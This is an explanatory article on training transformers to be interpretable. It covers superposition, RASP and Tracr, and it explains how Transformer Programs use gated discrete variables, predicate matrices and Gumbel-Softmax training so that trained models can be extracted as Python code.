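# Training transformers to be readable as discrete programs or sparse circuits

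## Background: transformers, circuits and why they are hard to read

Most of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Developers choose the training procedure, which sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the network does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and almost never do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those mechanisms.

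Most interpretability research studies networks that have already been trained. A smaller body of work changes the training to make networks easier to read. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained transformers that can be converted exactly into Python code. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Following a sentence through an ordinary transformer helps show why researchers would accept such restrictions.

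### From a sentence to a prediction

Given the input "Paris is in", a good language model should continue with "France". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This input has three. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector, or list of numbers, which also encodes the token's position in the sentence. The entries of the vector are called channels. A small model has hundreds of channels, and a large one can have tens of thousands.

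Each of the three positions now has a running vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own.

At the last position the stream at first holds only the information that the token is "in" and stands third. A prediction of "France" needs something from "Paris", two positions back, and attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by learned weights to get three shorter vectors: a key, which describes what the position contains; a query, which describes what kind of content matters to it; and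 a value, which is the content the head will pass on. Multiplying the query at "in" with each key gives one score per position. Suppose the scores are 4 for "Paris" and 1 each for "is" and "in". A function called softmax turns scores into positive shares that add up to one, in this case about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The head averages the three values in those proportions and adds the result to the stream at "in". In symbols:

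$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \text{output}=A\,(xW_V)\,W_O$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at all positions, the $W$s are learned weights, and $d_k$ is the length of a query.

The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), follows attention and processes each position separately. It computes $\sigma(xW_1)W_2$, which multiplies the position's vector $x$ by a weight matrix, applies a function $\sigma$ that typically sets negative numbers to zero (the ReLU), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries of $\sigma(xW_1)$ are the neurons. In the example, one neuron might become active when the stream holds both "in" and the copied information about Paris, and its output weights might push the prediction towards "France". Attention and MLP layers alternate, dozens of times in a large model, and a last step turns the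 final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The weights start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token in real text, and its error is measured by the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If that token is "France", the loss is 2.3 when the model gives it a probability of 10% and 0.1 when the model gives it 90%. Gradient descent uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats this on the next batch of text. Nothing in the procedure favours a tidy method over a messy one with the same loss. The account of Paris and France above is therefore plausible, but a real model may do something quite different.

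### Why trained weights are hard to read

Anyone with access to a model can read all its weights, but they explain very little on their own. Researchers want to find the circuit, which is the part of the network that carries out one particular behaviour, described as nodes and the connections between them. Sharkey and colleagues review the evidence against using neurons and attention heads, the obvious choices, as nodes, because a single neuron or head tends to respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

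Individual channels of the residual stream are also hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any given channel to mean anything in particular. The stream also has to carry information from far more neurons than it has channels. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the channels by a hundred to one.

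The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are neurons or channels. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it on purpose. They trained a tiny network to squeeze five features (properties of an input, here just five numbers of differing importance) through two channels and then recover them:

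$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

When all five features were always active, the network kept the two most important, gave each its own channel and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

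In the pentagon, five arrows of length one, 72 degrees apart, represent the five features. When one feature is fully on, a reading along a neighbouring arrow gives cos 72°, about 0.31, even though the neighbour is off. A reading along either of the two far arrows gives about −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and the constant $b$ can subtract the small positive ones. Readings can be wrong when several features are on together, but this seldom happens if all of them are rare. Neither channel stands for a single feature any more. Larger networks can represent many more features this way, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of channels.

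These results all come from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how much carries over to real ones. Researchers have observed that neurons in language models respond to unrelated things, but superposition is still a hypothesis for why this happens.

If features share channels, finding the right features would still not be enough to make a network readable, because the sharing also adds noise to the weights between them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied a network that passes 100 features through 20 channels and is trained only to output each feature unchanged. That task needs 100 connections, one from each feature to itself, but the shared channels create effective connections among all 10,000 pairs, and most of these are noise. Removing the small connections may not solve the problem, because genuine weights and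 noise overlapped in size in a real language model that the same research group had studied earlier. Olah and colleagues ask readers to have low confidence in all the claims in this informal note, but they suggest that this noise may be the main obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than its behaviour on one example.

Several methods try to get around these problems after training. Circuit analysis searches for the subgraph of heads and neurons behind one task, often by switching parts off and seeing how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector (the numbers a layer produces on a given input) as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The aim, according to *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), is to separate the vector into distinct, sparse factors. Transcoders, which *A Unified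 Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists among the variants, learn to imitate a whole MLP layer using units of which only a few are active at a time. Analysis after training has had real successes, such as the discovery that a small transformer had learned to do modular addition using Fourier transforms. But the dictionaries never reproduce the activations perfectly, so some of the computation remains unexplained, and a transcoder can match a layer's output without taking the same steps. Circuits cover narrow tasks and require a lot of manual work. Friedman and colleagues conclude that such methods do not yield a complete or faithful description, where faithful means true to the model's actual computation and not just its output.

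The alternative is to build models that are interpretable from the start. This approach is older than the transformer, and decision trees and linear models are the classic examples. Applying it to a transformer requires some idea of what a readable transformer would look like.

### RASP: the transformer as a programming language

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, supplied one. Their language RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) has only operations that a transformer can carry out. A program starts from two sequences: `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions counted from 0. Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to every index, change each position separately and correspond to the MLP. Moving information between positions takes a pair of operations that together correspond to an attention head:

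- `select` compares a key at every position with a query at every position and records true or false for each pair.
- `aggregate` takes a sequence of values and, for each position, averages the values at the positions it selected. If it selected only one, it copies that value.

A program to reverse a word needs two lines:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
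```

Take the word "star". The indices are 0, 1, 2, 3 and the length is 4, so `length - indices - 1` comes to 3, 2, 1, 0. These are the queries, and the plain indices are the keys. `select` puts a T wherever the two are equal:

| Position (query) | s (key 0) | t (key 1) | a (key 2) | r (key 3) | `aggregate` copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (3) | F | F | F | **T** | r |
| 1 (2) | F | F | **T** | F | a |
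| 2 (1) | F | **T** | F | F | t |
| 3 (0) | **T** | F | F | F | s |

The output is "rats". (RASP lets every position attend to every other, whereas a language model such as GPT-3 can only attend backwards.)

The RASP program has to compute the length, because no position starts out with it. It marks the first position with a 1 and the others with 0, has every position average these values over the entire word, which gives 1/4 for a four-letter word, and inverts the result. This uses one attention head, and the flip must come afterward because it needs the length. The program therefore needs two layers with one head each. Weiss and colleagues call working out such requirements "compiling", although they do not produce actual weights.

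They then checked the prediction by training transformers on reversal in the ordinary way. The best two-layer model reached 99.99% accuracy, while one-layer models averaged 23.1%. In the successful model, the second-layer head closely followed the `flip` pattern, but the first-layer head favoured the last position instead of spreading its attention evenly, as the length calculation requires. The trained model apparently computed the length differently, so the RASP program would have given a reader the right output but a partly wrong account of the mechanism.

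### Tracr, and why there is no way back

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights. They wanted models whose inner workings are known in advance, to use as test cases for interpretability tools. Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations and lists the values each variable could take. It then builds an attention head for each select-aggregate pair and an MLP, often a lookup table, for each elementwise step. Finally, it assigns these heads and MLPs to layers and writes out the weight matrices.

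The result is readable because each variable has its own channels in the residual stream, which nothing else may use. A variable with four possible values gets four channels, one holding a 1 and the others 0 (a one-hot vector). A purely numerical variable gets a single channel. A program that computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x" (for "xacx": 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2) compiles to 14 channels. Twelve hold the input, one marks whether the current letter is an "x", and one holds the answer.

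Tracr cannot generally be run backwards to recover a program from a trained model, because the models it produces use a tiny fraction of the weight settings a transformer can have, and nothing steers gradient descent towards them. In an ordinary trained model, a head attends to many positions to varying degrees, and a channel may serve several purposes. Language models also output probabilities that many components each adjust slightly, which RASP cannot express. Friedman and colleagues say there is "no clear way to map an arbitrary Transformer to a RASP program".

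Lindner and colleagues found that a little training can make source code an inaccurate description of the model compiled from it. They wrote and compiled a program that sorts numbers, froze the model's weights and trained only one added matrix, which compressed the residual stream into fewer channels. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly. But the average similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean a match, even though the training penalised differences between them. The original model stored each number's target position as a one-hot vector, while the compressed model seemed to use a single numerical channel instead.

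Friedman and colleagues constrain the transformer throughout training so that it stays readable. Its residual stream may hold only discrete, named variables, each in its own channels, so whatever training finds corresponds to a program. OpenAI's researchers limit the connections instead of prescribing variables. Each neuron connects to a few dozen others, compared with thousands in an ordinary model. Elhage and colleagues suggested that ordinary networks use superposition to noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones, and OpenAI is in effect betting that something like the larger, sparser network can be trained directly. The resulting model does not convert into code, and researchers still have to find its circuits and work out what they do.

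## The restrictions that make a transformer convertible to code

An ordinary attention head can build its queries, keys and values from any mixture of the channels in the residual stream, weighted by any real numbers, so no short piece of code describes it. Friedman and colleagues restrict each part of the transformer to a finite list of settings, each of which corresponds to a few lines of Python. Training picks a setting for each part by adjusting probabilities over the options.

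Their smallest model illustrates most of the restrictions. Its task is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model has to use a pattern that appears only in its current input. The input alternates between letters and numbers and ends with a letter, as in a1b2b2a. If that letter has occurred before, the model should output the number that followed it, which here is 1. Otherwise, it should output "unknown". The vocabulary has ten tokens: the letters a to d, the numbers 0 to 3, a start token that opens every sequence, and a padding token that fills out short ones. The model has two layers with one attention head each, and no MLPs.

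### Named variables

The residual stream of a Transformer Program contains only named variables. Most are categorical, and as in Tracr, a categorical variable with $k$ possible values has its own $k$ one-hot channels. All categorical variables in a model have the same $k$, which is 10 here. The stream starts with two of them, `tokens` and `positions`, so each position begins with 20 channels. The start token occupies position 0, so the final "a" of a1b2b2a is at position 7, and its two 1s are in the "a" channel of `tokens` and the 7 channel of `positions`.

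No two variables share a channel, so superposition is impossible. An ordinary residual stream can represent a feature more or less strongly, and later layers can respond in proportion, but a categorical variable can only take one of its discrete values. These restrictions let a reader interpret the stream at every layer as a list of names and values, such as `tokens = a` and `positions = 7`.

Each attention head writes its result as a new categorical variable, in new channels at the end of the stream:

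$$x_i=[\,x_{i-1};\;h(x_{i-1})\,]$$

Here $x_{i-1}$ is the stream before layer $i$ and $h$ is the head. This looks like a departure from the ordinary transformer, where heads add to existing channels, but it amounts to the same thing as adding to channels that held only zeros until then. A model with $L$ layers and $H$ such heads per layer ends up with a stream of width

$$(2+L\times H)\times k$$

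which for the small model is $(2+2\times1)\times10=40$. Three layers of eight heads with $k=8$ would need 208 channels.

Because nothing overwrites a variable, its name means the same thing throughout the program. However, the residual stream gets wider with every head, whereas an ordinary one keeps the same width. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformers that instead write new values over old ones in the same channels. That keeps the width down, but a reader has to know which layer a value comes from as well as which variable.

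### Gates that choose what a head reads

A head needs a query, a key and a value. In a Transformer Program each of these must be exactly one variable from the stream, and a gate selects it. The gate is a one-hot vector $\pi$ with one entry for each of the $m$ variables available at that layer. It takes the place of the freely learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ by fixing what they look like:

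$$W=\begin{bmatrix}\pi_1 I_k\\ \vdots\\ \pi_m I_k\end{bmatrix}$$

$I_k$ is the $k\times k$ identity matrix. In the first layer of the small model, the gate $\pi=(0,1)$ gives a matrix with ten rows of zeros above a $10\times10$ identity. Multiplying the stream by this matrix drops `tokens` and leaves `positions` unchanged.

The first head has three gates with two options each, so it can be wired in eight ways. The second head can also read the first head's output, so its gates have three options each and it can be wired in 27 ways. The gate settings give a complete diagram of which part reads from which. The same diagram for an ordinary transformer would have a connection of some strength nearly everywhere.

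The restriction is severe, though. A head in a Transformer Program cannot attend only to occurrences of the letter "a" near the beginning, because its query and key can each hold only one variable. An MLP would first have to combine letter and position into a new variable, which a head in a later layer could read. The networks that Smolensky and colleagues compile, by contrast, allow several variables in one query.

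### The predicate matrix

With its inputs chosen, the head has to determine which positions match. It does this with a predicate matrix, a $k\times k$ grid of 0s and 1s that has a row for each query value, a column for each key value, and exactly one 1 in each row. Every query value therefore has a single key value as its match, although two query values may have the same one. The scores are

$$S=x\,W_Q\,W_{\text{predicate}}\,(x\,W_K)^\top$$

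From left to right, $xW_Q$ picks out the query value at each position. Multiplying by the predicate matrix replaces it with the key value it should match. Comparing this with $xW_K$, the actual key value at each position, gives 1 where the two agree and 0 elsewhere. The result is the same kind of true-or-false table that `select` produces in RASP. The `==` test in the RASP reversal program is the special case in which the predicate matrix is the identity, so each value matches itself.

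For $k=10$ there are ten billion possible predicate matrices, and any one of them can be written in ten short lines of code. An ordinary head can express much more. For example, a "less than" test, which several of the RASP programs for sorting depend on, needs the query value 5 to match all the key values from 0 to 4, but a row with a single 1 can match only one key value. Friedman and colleagues tried allowing more than one 1 per row, but in preliminary experiments the models performed about as well as before and were harder to understand.

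### Hard attention

In an ordinary transformer, a head whose query matches two positions averages their values. If one position holds "1" and the other "2", the average is half of each, which is not a valid value for a categorical variable. A categorical head therefore uses hard attention, copying only from the position with the highest score.

Scores of 0 and 1 often leave the choice open, so two more rules are necessary. When several positions match, the head copies from the nearest. The implementation multiplies each score by a factor that falls from 1 for an adjacent position to $1/N$ at the far end of a sequence of $N$ tokens. The querying position itself also gets only $1/N$, so a head copies from its own position only as a last resort. When no position matches, the head copies from the first token in the sequence. For this, the score of the first position gets a correction:

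$$\bar S_{i,1}=S_{i,1}+\bigl(1-\max_j S_{i,j}\bigr)$$

The term in brackets is 1 if query $i$ has no match at all and 0 otherwise.

The fallback makes a start-token output slightly ambiguous on its own, because the head may have matched either the first position or nothing. Two other designs avoid this ambiguity. In *ALTA* (2024), which compiles hand-specified programs into transformers, a head's output can be null, and in the networks of Smolensky and colleagues, a query without a match attends to no position. With the fallback, every variable always has one of its $k$ ordinary values.

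Hard attention cannot compute averages, which rules out some RASP techniques. For example, the RASP program for reversing a word found the word's length by averaging a marker over all positions. Friedman and colleagues give a version that works without averaging. Their input has an end token, and a head copies that token's position to every other position. In this head's predicate matrix, every row has its 1 in the end token's column.

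They also considered letting heads rank their matches by a learned score, so that a head could prefer some key values to others. This is closer to ordinary attention, and they say it would be fairly easy to add. However, each query value would then need an ordering of all $k$ possible key values instead of just one key value. With $k=10$, the number of options per query value would rise from 10 to 3,628,800, and a reader who saw position 7 attend to position 2 would learn much less about the rule behind it.

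### The in-context example, step by step

In the trained model, head 1 reads `positions` as both query and key, and `tokens` as the value. Head 2 reads `tokens` as the query, the output of head 1 as the key, and `tokens` again as the value. Condensed, and with simpler names, the main lines of the resulting Python look like this:

```
def predicate_1(query, key):
    if query in {1, 9}: return key == 0
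    if query == 2: return key == 1
    if query == 3: return key == 2
    # ... similar lines for the other positions

head_1 = copy_closest(query=positions, key=positions,
                      value=tokens, match=predicate_1)

def predicate_2(query, key):
    if query == "a": return key == "a"
    if query == "b": return key == "b"
    # ... similar lines for the other tokens

head_2 = copy_closest(query=tokens, key=head_1,
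                      value=tokens, match=predicate_2)
```

Each `if` is one row of a predicate matrix, or several rows that share a key value. The function `copy_closest` combines two steps of the original code, selecting a position and copying from it, and applies the rules for ties and missing matches. For this task a position can attend only to earlier positions, as in a language model.

On the input a1b2b2a, the four variables take these values:

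| `positions` | `tokens` | Head 1 output | Head 2 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | start |
| 1 | a | start | start |
| 2 | 1 | **a** | start |
| 3 | b | 1 | start |
| 4 | 2 | b | start |
| 5 | b | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | b | start |
| 7 | a | 2 | **1** |

Head 1 copies the previous token, so at position 2, where the token is "1", it writes "a". At position 7, head 2's query is "a", which `predicate_2` pairs with the key value "a". Only position 2 has "a" as its head 1 output, so head 2 copies the token at that position, "1", which is the right answer. Researchers call this two-step pattern an induction head, and Elhage and colleagues had already identified it in ordinary transformers.

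The letter b first appears at position 3. No earlier position has "b" as its head 1 output, so head 2 follows the fallback rule and copies the start token. A start token at a letter therefore means that the letter is new, and the model's final step can turn it into "unknown". At the numbers, where the task asks for no answer, the missing lines of `predicate_2` pair every token with padding. Padding never appears as a key there, so head 2 copies the start token again.

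The model answered every example in a held-out test set correctly, though it was the best of five training runs. Friedman and colleagues describe head 1 as attending to the previous position, but the code has a small exception. Position 9 shares a line with position 1, so it attends to position 0 instead of position 8. This appears harmless, because 9 is the last possible position and no later one can use what head 1 copied there.

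The code also has ten separate cases instead of a rule like "position minus one", and the reader has to notice that eight of them follow a pattern. A programmer would have written a rule that works for sequences of any length, but this program has no case for position 10.

### Heads that count

Copying from one position is a poor way to count, so Friedman and colleagues added a different kind of head for tasks that need it. The stream gets an extra numerical variable called `ones`, a single channel that always equals 1. A numerical head uses gates and a predicate matrix as before, but it adds up the values at all the matching positions:

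$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}S_{i,j}\,\text{var}[j]$$

If it reads the variable `ones`, the result is the number of matches. The rules for ties and missing matches no longer apply, since several matches add up and no match gives 0.

In the histogram benchmark task, the model must output the number of times each token occurs in the input, so [1, 5, 1, 2] should give [2, 1, 2, 1]. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) examines a program trained on this task. One head in the program's first layer reads `tokens` as both query and key and `ones` as the value. Its predicate pairs the token 4 with itself, so at any position that holds a 4, the head counts all the 4s.

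An ordinary attention head cannot count by itself because it returns an average, not a sum. Tracr needs an attention layer followed by an MLP to get a count. The numerical head therefore adds an ability more than it restricts the model, but its outputs are restricted to whole numbers within a known range. With inputs of at most eight tokens, a head that reads `ones` gives a result from 0 to 8. A numerical head in a later layer can add up those results, so its maximum is the square of the input length, here 64. In one of the programs that Lee and colleagues traced, seven copies of the same number produce a count of 7 at each of the seven positions and then a sum of 49.

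RASP allows any number as a variable. Transformer Programs could also have learned numerical inputs, but the MLPs that read them might then have too many possible inputs to list, and the method for making MLPs readable depends on listing those inputs.

### MLPs as lookup tables

An ordinary MLP reads the entire stream, and each neuron can respond to any blend of what it finds there. An MLP in a Transformer Program reads a small number $\ell$ of variables, which gates select, and writes one new categorical variable:

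$$z=\text{one-hot}\bigl(\arg\max f(x\,W_{\text{in}})\bigr)$$

The function $f$ is a small neural network with one hidden layer and real-valued weights, so it is as hard to read as any other. But its $\ell$ inputs are categorical, with $k$ possible values each, so there are only $k^\ell$ combinations. Running the network on every combination and recording the outputs in a table describes it completely. Friedman and colleagues use two inputs in every experiment, so the table has 64 entries when $k=8$ and 1,024 when $k=32$, the value they used for labelling names in news text. With three inputs and $k=8$, it would have 512.

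Some MLPs read numerical variables instead, and the size of their tables depends on the ranges of those variables. For example, a table for two counts between 0 and 8 covers 81 combinations, while a table for two sums between 0 and 64 covers 4,225.

In the reversal program, for example, the first head copies the end token's position to every position, and an MLP then has to subtract the current position from it. In "star", with a start token at position 0, the letters occupy positions 1 to 4 and the end token is at 5. At position 1, the table needs an entry that maps (5, 1) to 4, the position of the "r", and at position 2 it needs one that maps (5, 2) to 3. A second head then copies the letter from the position the MLP wrote. As with the positions in the in-context example, the table would contain the correct results, but nothing in it would identify the operation as subtraction.

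This differs from hand-written code, and some later work tries to close the gap. *Weights to Code* (2026) describes Transformer Programs as limited to bounded formalisms, typically finite grids or categorical variables. It proposes another restricted architecture, the Discrete Transformer. A search over formulas can recover compact algebraic expressions from its trained weights.

A table can also be complete and still leave its purpose unclear. In the double histogram task, the model has to output, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as that token does. Friedman and colleagues show an MLP from one such program that reads a count and returns 4 if the count is 0 or 1, and 0 if it is higher. These outputs are arbitrary codes that don't correspond to anything in the task. The function evidently separates tokens that occur once from tokens that occur repeatedly, but to find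 out what the model does with that distinction, a reader has to trace where the program uses the new variable.

Because every MLP is limited to two variables, a computation with many inputs also has to pass through a chain of parts. In the programs that Lee and colleagues wrote by hand, this sometimes took many layers or very large tables.

### Splitting words into variables

For the small tasks, `tokens` has one value per token in the vocabulary. This is impractical for real text. Friedman and colleagues used the 10,000 most common words for their experiments on news sentences, and a variable with 10,000 values would need a predicate matrix with 100 million entries.

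Several smaller categorical variables replace `tokens` and together stand for the word. The best program for labelling names used four, each with 32 values, so a word takes up 128 channels. These allow over a million combinations, which is ample for 10,000 words. Each word's value for each variable is learned during training.

These variables have no meaningful names, so a reader has to work out what a value means from the words that share it. One value of the variable `Var3` includes "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England". Another covers "at", "In" and "Saturday". A third includes "during", "leader", "quoted" and "manager", with no clear connection between them. One of the program's heads copies the previous word's `Var3` value, so its output is the same whether that word is "during" or "leader". The head's rule is as precise as in the letter-and-number task, but the values it works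 on are much vaguer.

### The classifier keeps its real-valued weights

The restrictions don't apply to the model's last step, a classifier that turns the final stream into an answer. The classifier has a real-valued weight for every combination of channel and possible answer. For each possible answer, a categorical variable contributes the weight for its current value, and a numerical variable contributes its weight multiplied by its value. The classifier adds up these contributions, and the model chooses the answer with the highest total. In their slides, Friedman and colleagues call the two halves of the model a "discrete feature extractor" and a "continuous feature classifier".

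In the double histogram program, the MLP outputs 0 for tokens that occur repeatedly, which raises the scores of answers 1 and 2 and lowers those of larger answers. This makes sense because an input of at most eight tokens has little room for several different tokens that each occur many times. An output of 4 favours answers above 1. The MLP only partly determines the answer, because other variables also add weights to the same scores.

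The exact if-then rules in the code therefore end in a weighted vote, and the weights are in a separate table that is as much a part of the program as the Python code. The vote is linear, though, so each variable contributes a single number to an answer, regardless of the other variables, and a reader can list and compare all the contributions. The in-context model has four such numbers per answer. A larger program that Lee and colleagues examined has 96 heads and MLPs, whose outputs all feed into the vote.

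## Training the discrete choices and extracting the Python

Gradient descent changes a model's weights in small steps, but a gate in a Transformer Program must read either `tokens` or `positions`. If the model scored each option and used the highest, a tiny change in a score would almost never change which option it used, so the loss would stay the same and the gradient would be zero. There are also too many programs to try them all. The small in-context model has 216 possible wirings, and each of its two heads has ten billion possible predicate matrices, giving about 2 × 10²² programs.

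Friedman and colleagues instead train a probability distribution over programs. Every gate has a score for each variable it could read, and every row of a predicate matrix has a score for each key value it could match. The small model has 215 of these scores. A softmax turns each set of scores into probabilities, and drawing one option from every set gives a complete program. Training minimises the average loss of the programs drawn in this way:

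$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid\Phi)}\Bigl[\mathbb E_{w,y}\bigl[-\log p(y\mid w;\theta)\bigr]\Bigr]\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbb E_{w,y}\bigl[-\log p(y\mid w;\theta_s)\bigr]$$

$\Phi$ stands for all the scores, $\theta$ for one program, $w$ for an input and $y$ for its correct answer. The right-hand side estimates the average from $S$ sampled programs. Friedman and colleagues used one sample per training step.

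This average changes smoothly with the scores. If programs that read `positions` at some gate tend to have lower loss, raising the score for `positions` lowers the expected loss. However, the random draw still blocks the gradient, because a draw of `tokens` doesn't show how the loss would change if the score were slightly different.

### Gumbel-Softmax

The solution starts with another way of making the same draw. This method adds $g_j=-\log(-\log u_j)$ to the score of each option $j$, where each $u_j$ is a separate random number between 0 and 1, and picks the option with the highest total. *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) calls this the Gumbel-Max trick, after the distribution that the $g_j$ follow. The trick selects each option with exactly its softmax probability. For three options with scores 2, 1 and 0, those probabilities are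 67%, 24% and 9%.

All the randomness now comes from numbers that do not depend on the scores, and the only step without a useful gradient is taking the highest total. Jang, Gu and Poole, in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), replace that step with a softmax:

$$y_i=\frac{\exp\bigl((z_i+g_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j\exp\bigl((z_j+g_j)/\tau\bigr)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of option $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how decisive the result is. The effect is easiest to see without the noise, using the same three scores:

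| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The noise sometimes puts a lower-scoring option ahead. If the random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the noise terms are about −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, and the totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37. The second option then gets a share of 0.44 at temperature 3 and 0.79 at temperature 0.5. Training therefore also tries lower-scoring options, and it tries them more often the higher their scores are.

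A low temperature gives nearly discrete choices but poor gradients. The derivative of the share $y_i$ with respect to its own score is $y_i(1-y_i)/\tau$. At temperature 0.01, this is nearly zero when one option is clearly ahead and 25 when two options tie. A high temperature gives useful gradients for every option, but it trains a network that blends the options in a way no program could reproduce.

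Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01, multiplying it by the same factor at every step. For the algorithmic tasks, a run lasts 250 epochs (passes through the training data), or roughly 8,000 steps. The temperature reaches 0.5 about a third of the way through and 0.17 by the midpoint. They relax hard attention in the same way as the gates and predicate matrices, so early in training a head averages the values at several positions. The hidden weights of the MLPs and the classifier's weights are ordinary real numbers and need no relaxation. Each model for the algorithmic tasks took five to fifteen minutes to train on a single Nvidia RTX 2080, a consumer graphics card.

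### From scores to Python

Once training ends, the conversion is automatic:

1. For every gate and predicate row, the converter keeps the option with the highest score and adds no noise. Since the choices are independent, this gives the most probable program overall.
2. Every categorical head switches from averaging over positions to copying from the single best one.
3. Each head's predicate matrix becomes a function made of `if` statements, as in the in-context example.
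4. Library calls apply the predicate: `select_closest` and `aggregate` for a categorical head, `select` and `aggregate_sum` for a counting head.
5. The converter writes out each MLP's lookup table, with the most common output as the default.
6. The classifier's weights go into a separate file, which the Python code reads to choose an answer.

The converter takes further steps to make the code easier to read. The model represents a categorical value as a channel number, but a head that copies `tokens` must output a token, so the converter can trace values through the program and print "a" instead of a number. It also removes branches that no input can reach. For example, both gates of the MLP in the double histogram program selected the same variable, so the MLP needs only one `if` instead of an 81-entry table. These simplifications cut the best program for checking whether brackets balance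 from 9,975 lines to 892, and the reversal program from 1,893 lines to 713.

The process involves three versions of the model. The soft model is the relaxed network that gradient descent trains. The hard model is the same network after steps 1 and 2, with every choice discrete. The extracted program is the Python code. Converting the soft model to the hard one can change its behavior a great deal, but converting the hard model to Python should not, because the code lists exactly what each part does. Friedman and colleagues call the hard model and the program functionally identical.

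### Accuracy lost on the way

A soft gate can pass on information that a hard gate cannot. If it gives `tokens` and `positions` equal shares, its output at position 7 of a1b2b2a has two entries of one half, one for the letter "a" and one for the number 7. Later layers can learn to use both. Once the gate is made hard, it passes on only one of them, and layers that relied on the other may stop working.

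Lee and colleagues measured how much accuracy was lost when they extracted a program from a model that learned to add numbers of one or two digits. At epoch 71 of a 500-epoch run, the soft model reached a sequence accuracy, the share of examples in which every scored position is correct, of 90.50%. The program extracted from that checkpoint got all the answer digits right in only 14.16% of 5,000 examples. The program's score ignores the filler tokens after the answer, which the neural models' usual score includes, so the difference in scoring should, if anything, have favoured the program.

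If the run followed the standard schedule, the temperature at epoch 71 was still about 1.3. At that temperature, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of roughly 0.60, 0.28 and 0.13 before noise, so the checkpoint was far from discrete. The remaining epochs sharpened the model's choices, and it finished at 56.12%, 34 points below the soft peak but far above the early checkpoint's result as code. Gradual sharpening evidently lets the model recover much, but not all, of its computation in discrete form.

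This makes soft accuracy a bad guide to which model to keep. The addition run that finished best, at 69.60%, was not the one with the highest peak soft accuracy. Lee and colleagues therefore use a run's final checkpoint as their standard for evaluation.

Results also vary a lot with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the noise. Lee and colleagues trained five double histogram models on data with a wider mix of counts. All five models exceeded 99.89% soft sequence accuracy at some point in training, but their final programs scored 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%. Training five models and keeping the best, as Friedman and colleagues do, would give a perfect score here. That is a reasonable way to get a good program, but the best score alone doesn't show how often training fails.

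Sometimes the search fails to find a known solution at all. Friedman and colleagues studied this with the reversal program described earlier, in which one head finds the end token, an MLP subtracts positions, and another head copies the right letter. They trained a two-layer model on sequences of up to 16 tokens, with some of its parts already set to this solution. The scores below are token accuracy, the share of individual output positions that are correct, in three runs each:

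| Parts left to random initialisation | Token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All of them | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |
| Only the MLP's hidden weights and the classifier | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Also the MLP's gates | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| Also the first head's gates | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Also the first head's predicate matrix | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| Also the second head's gates | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| Also the second head's predicate matrix | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |

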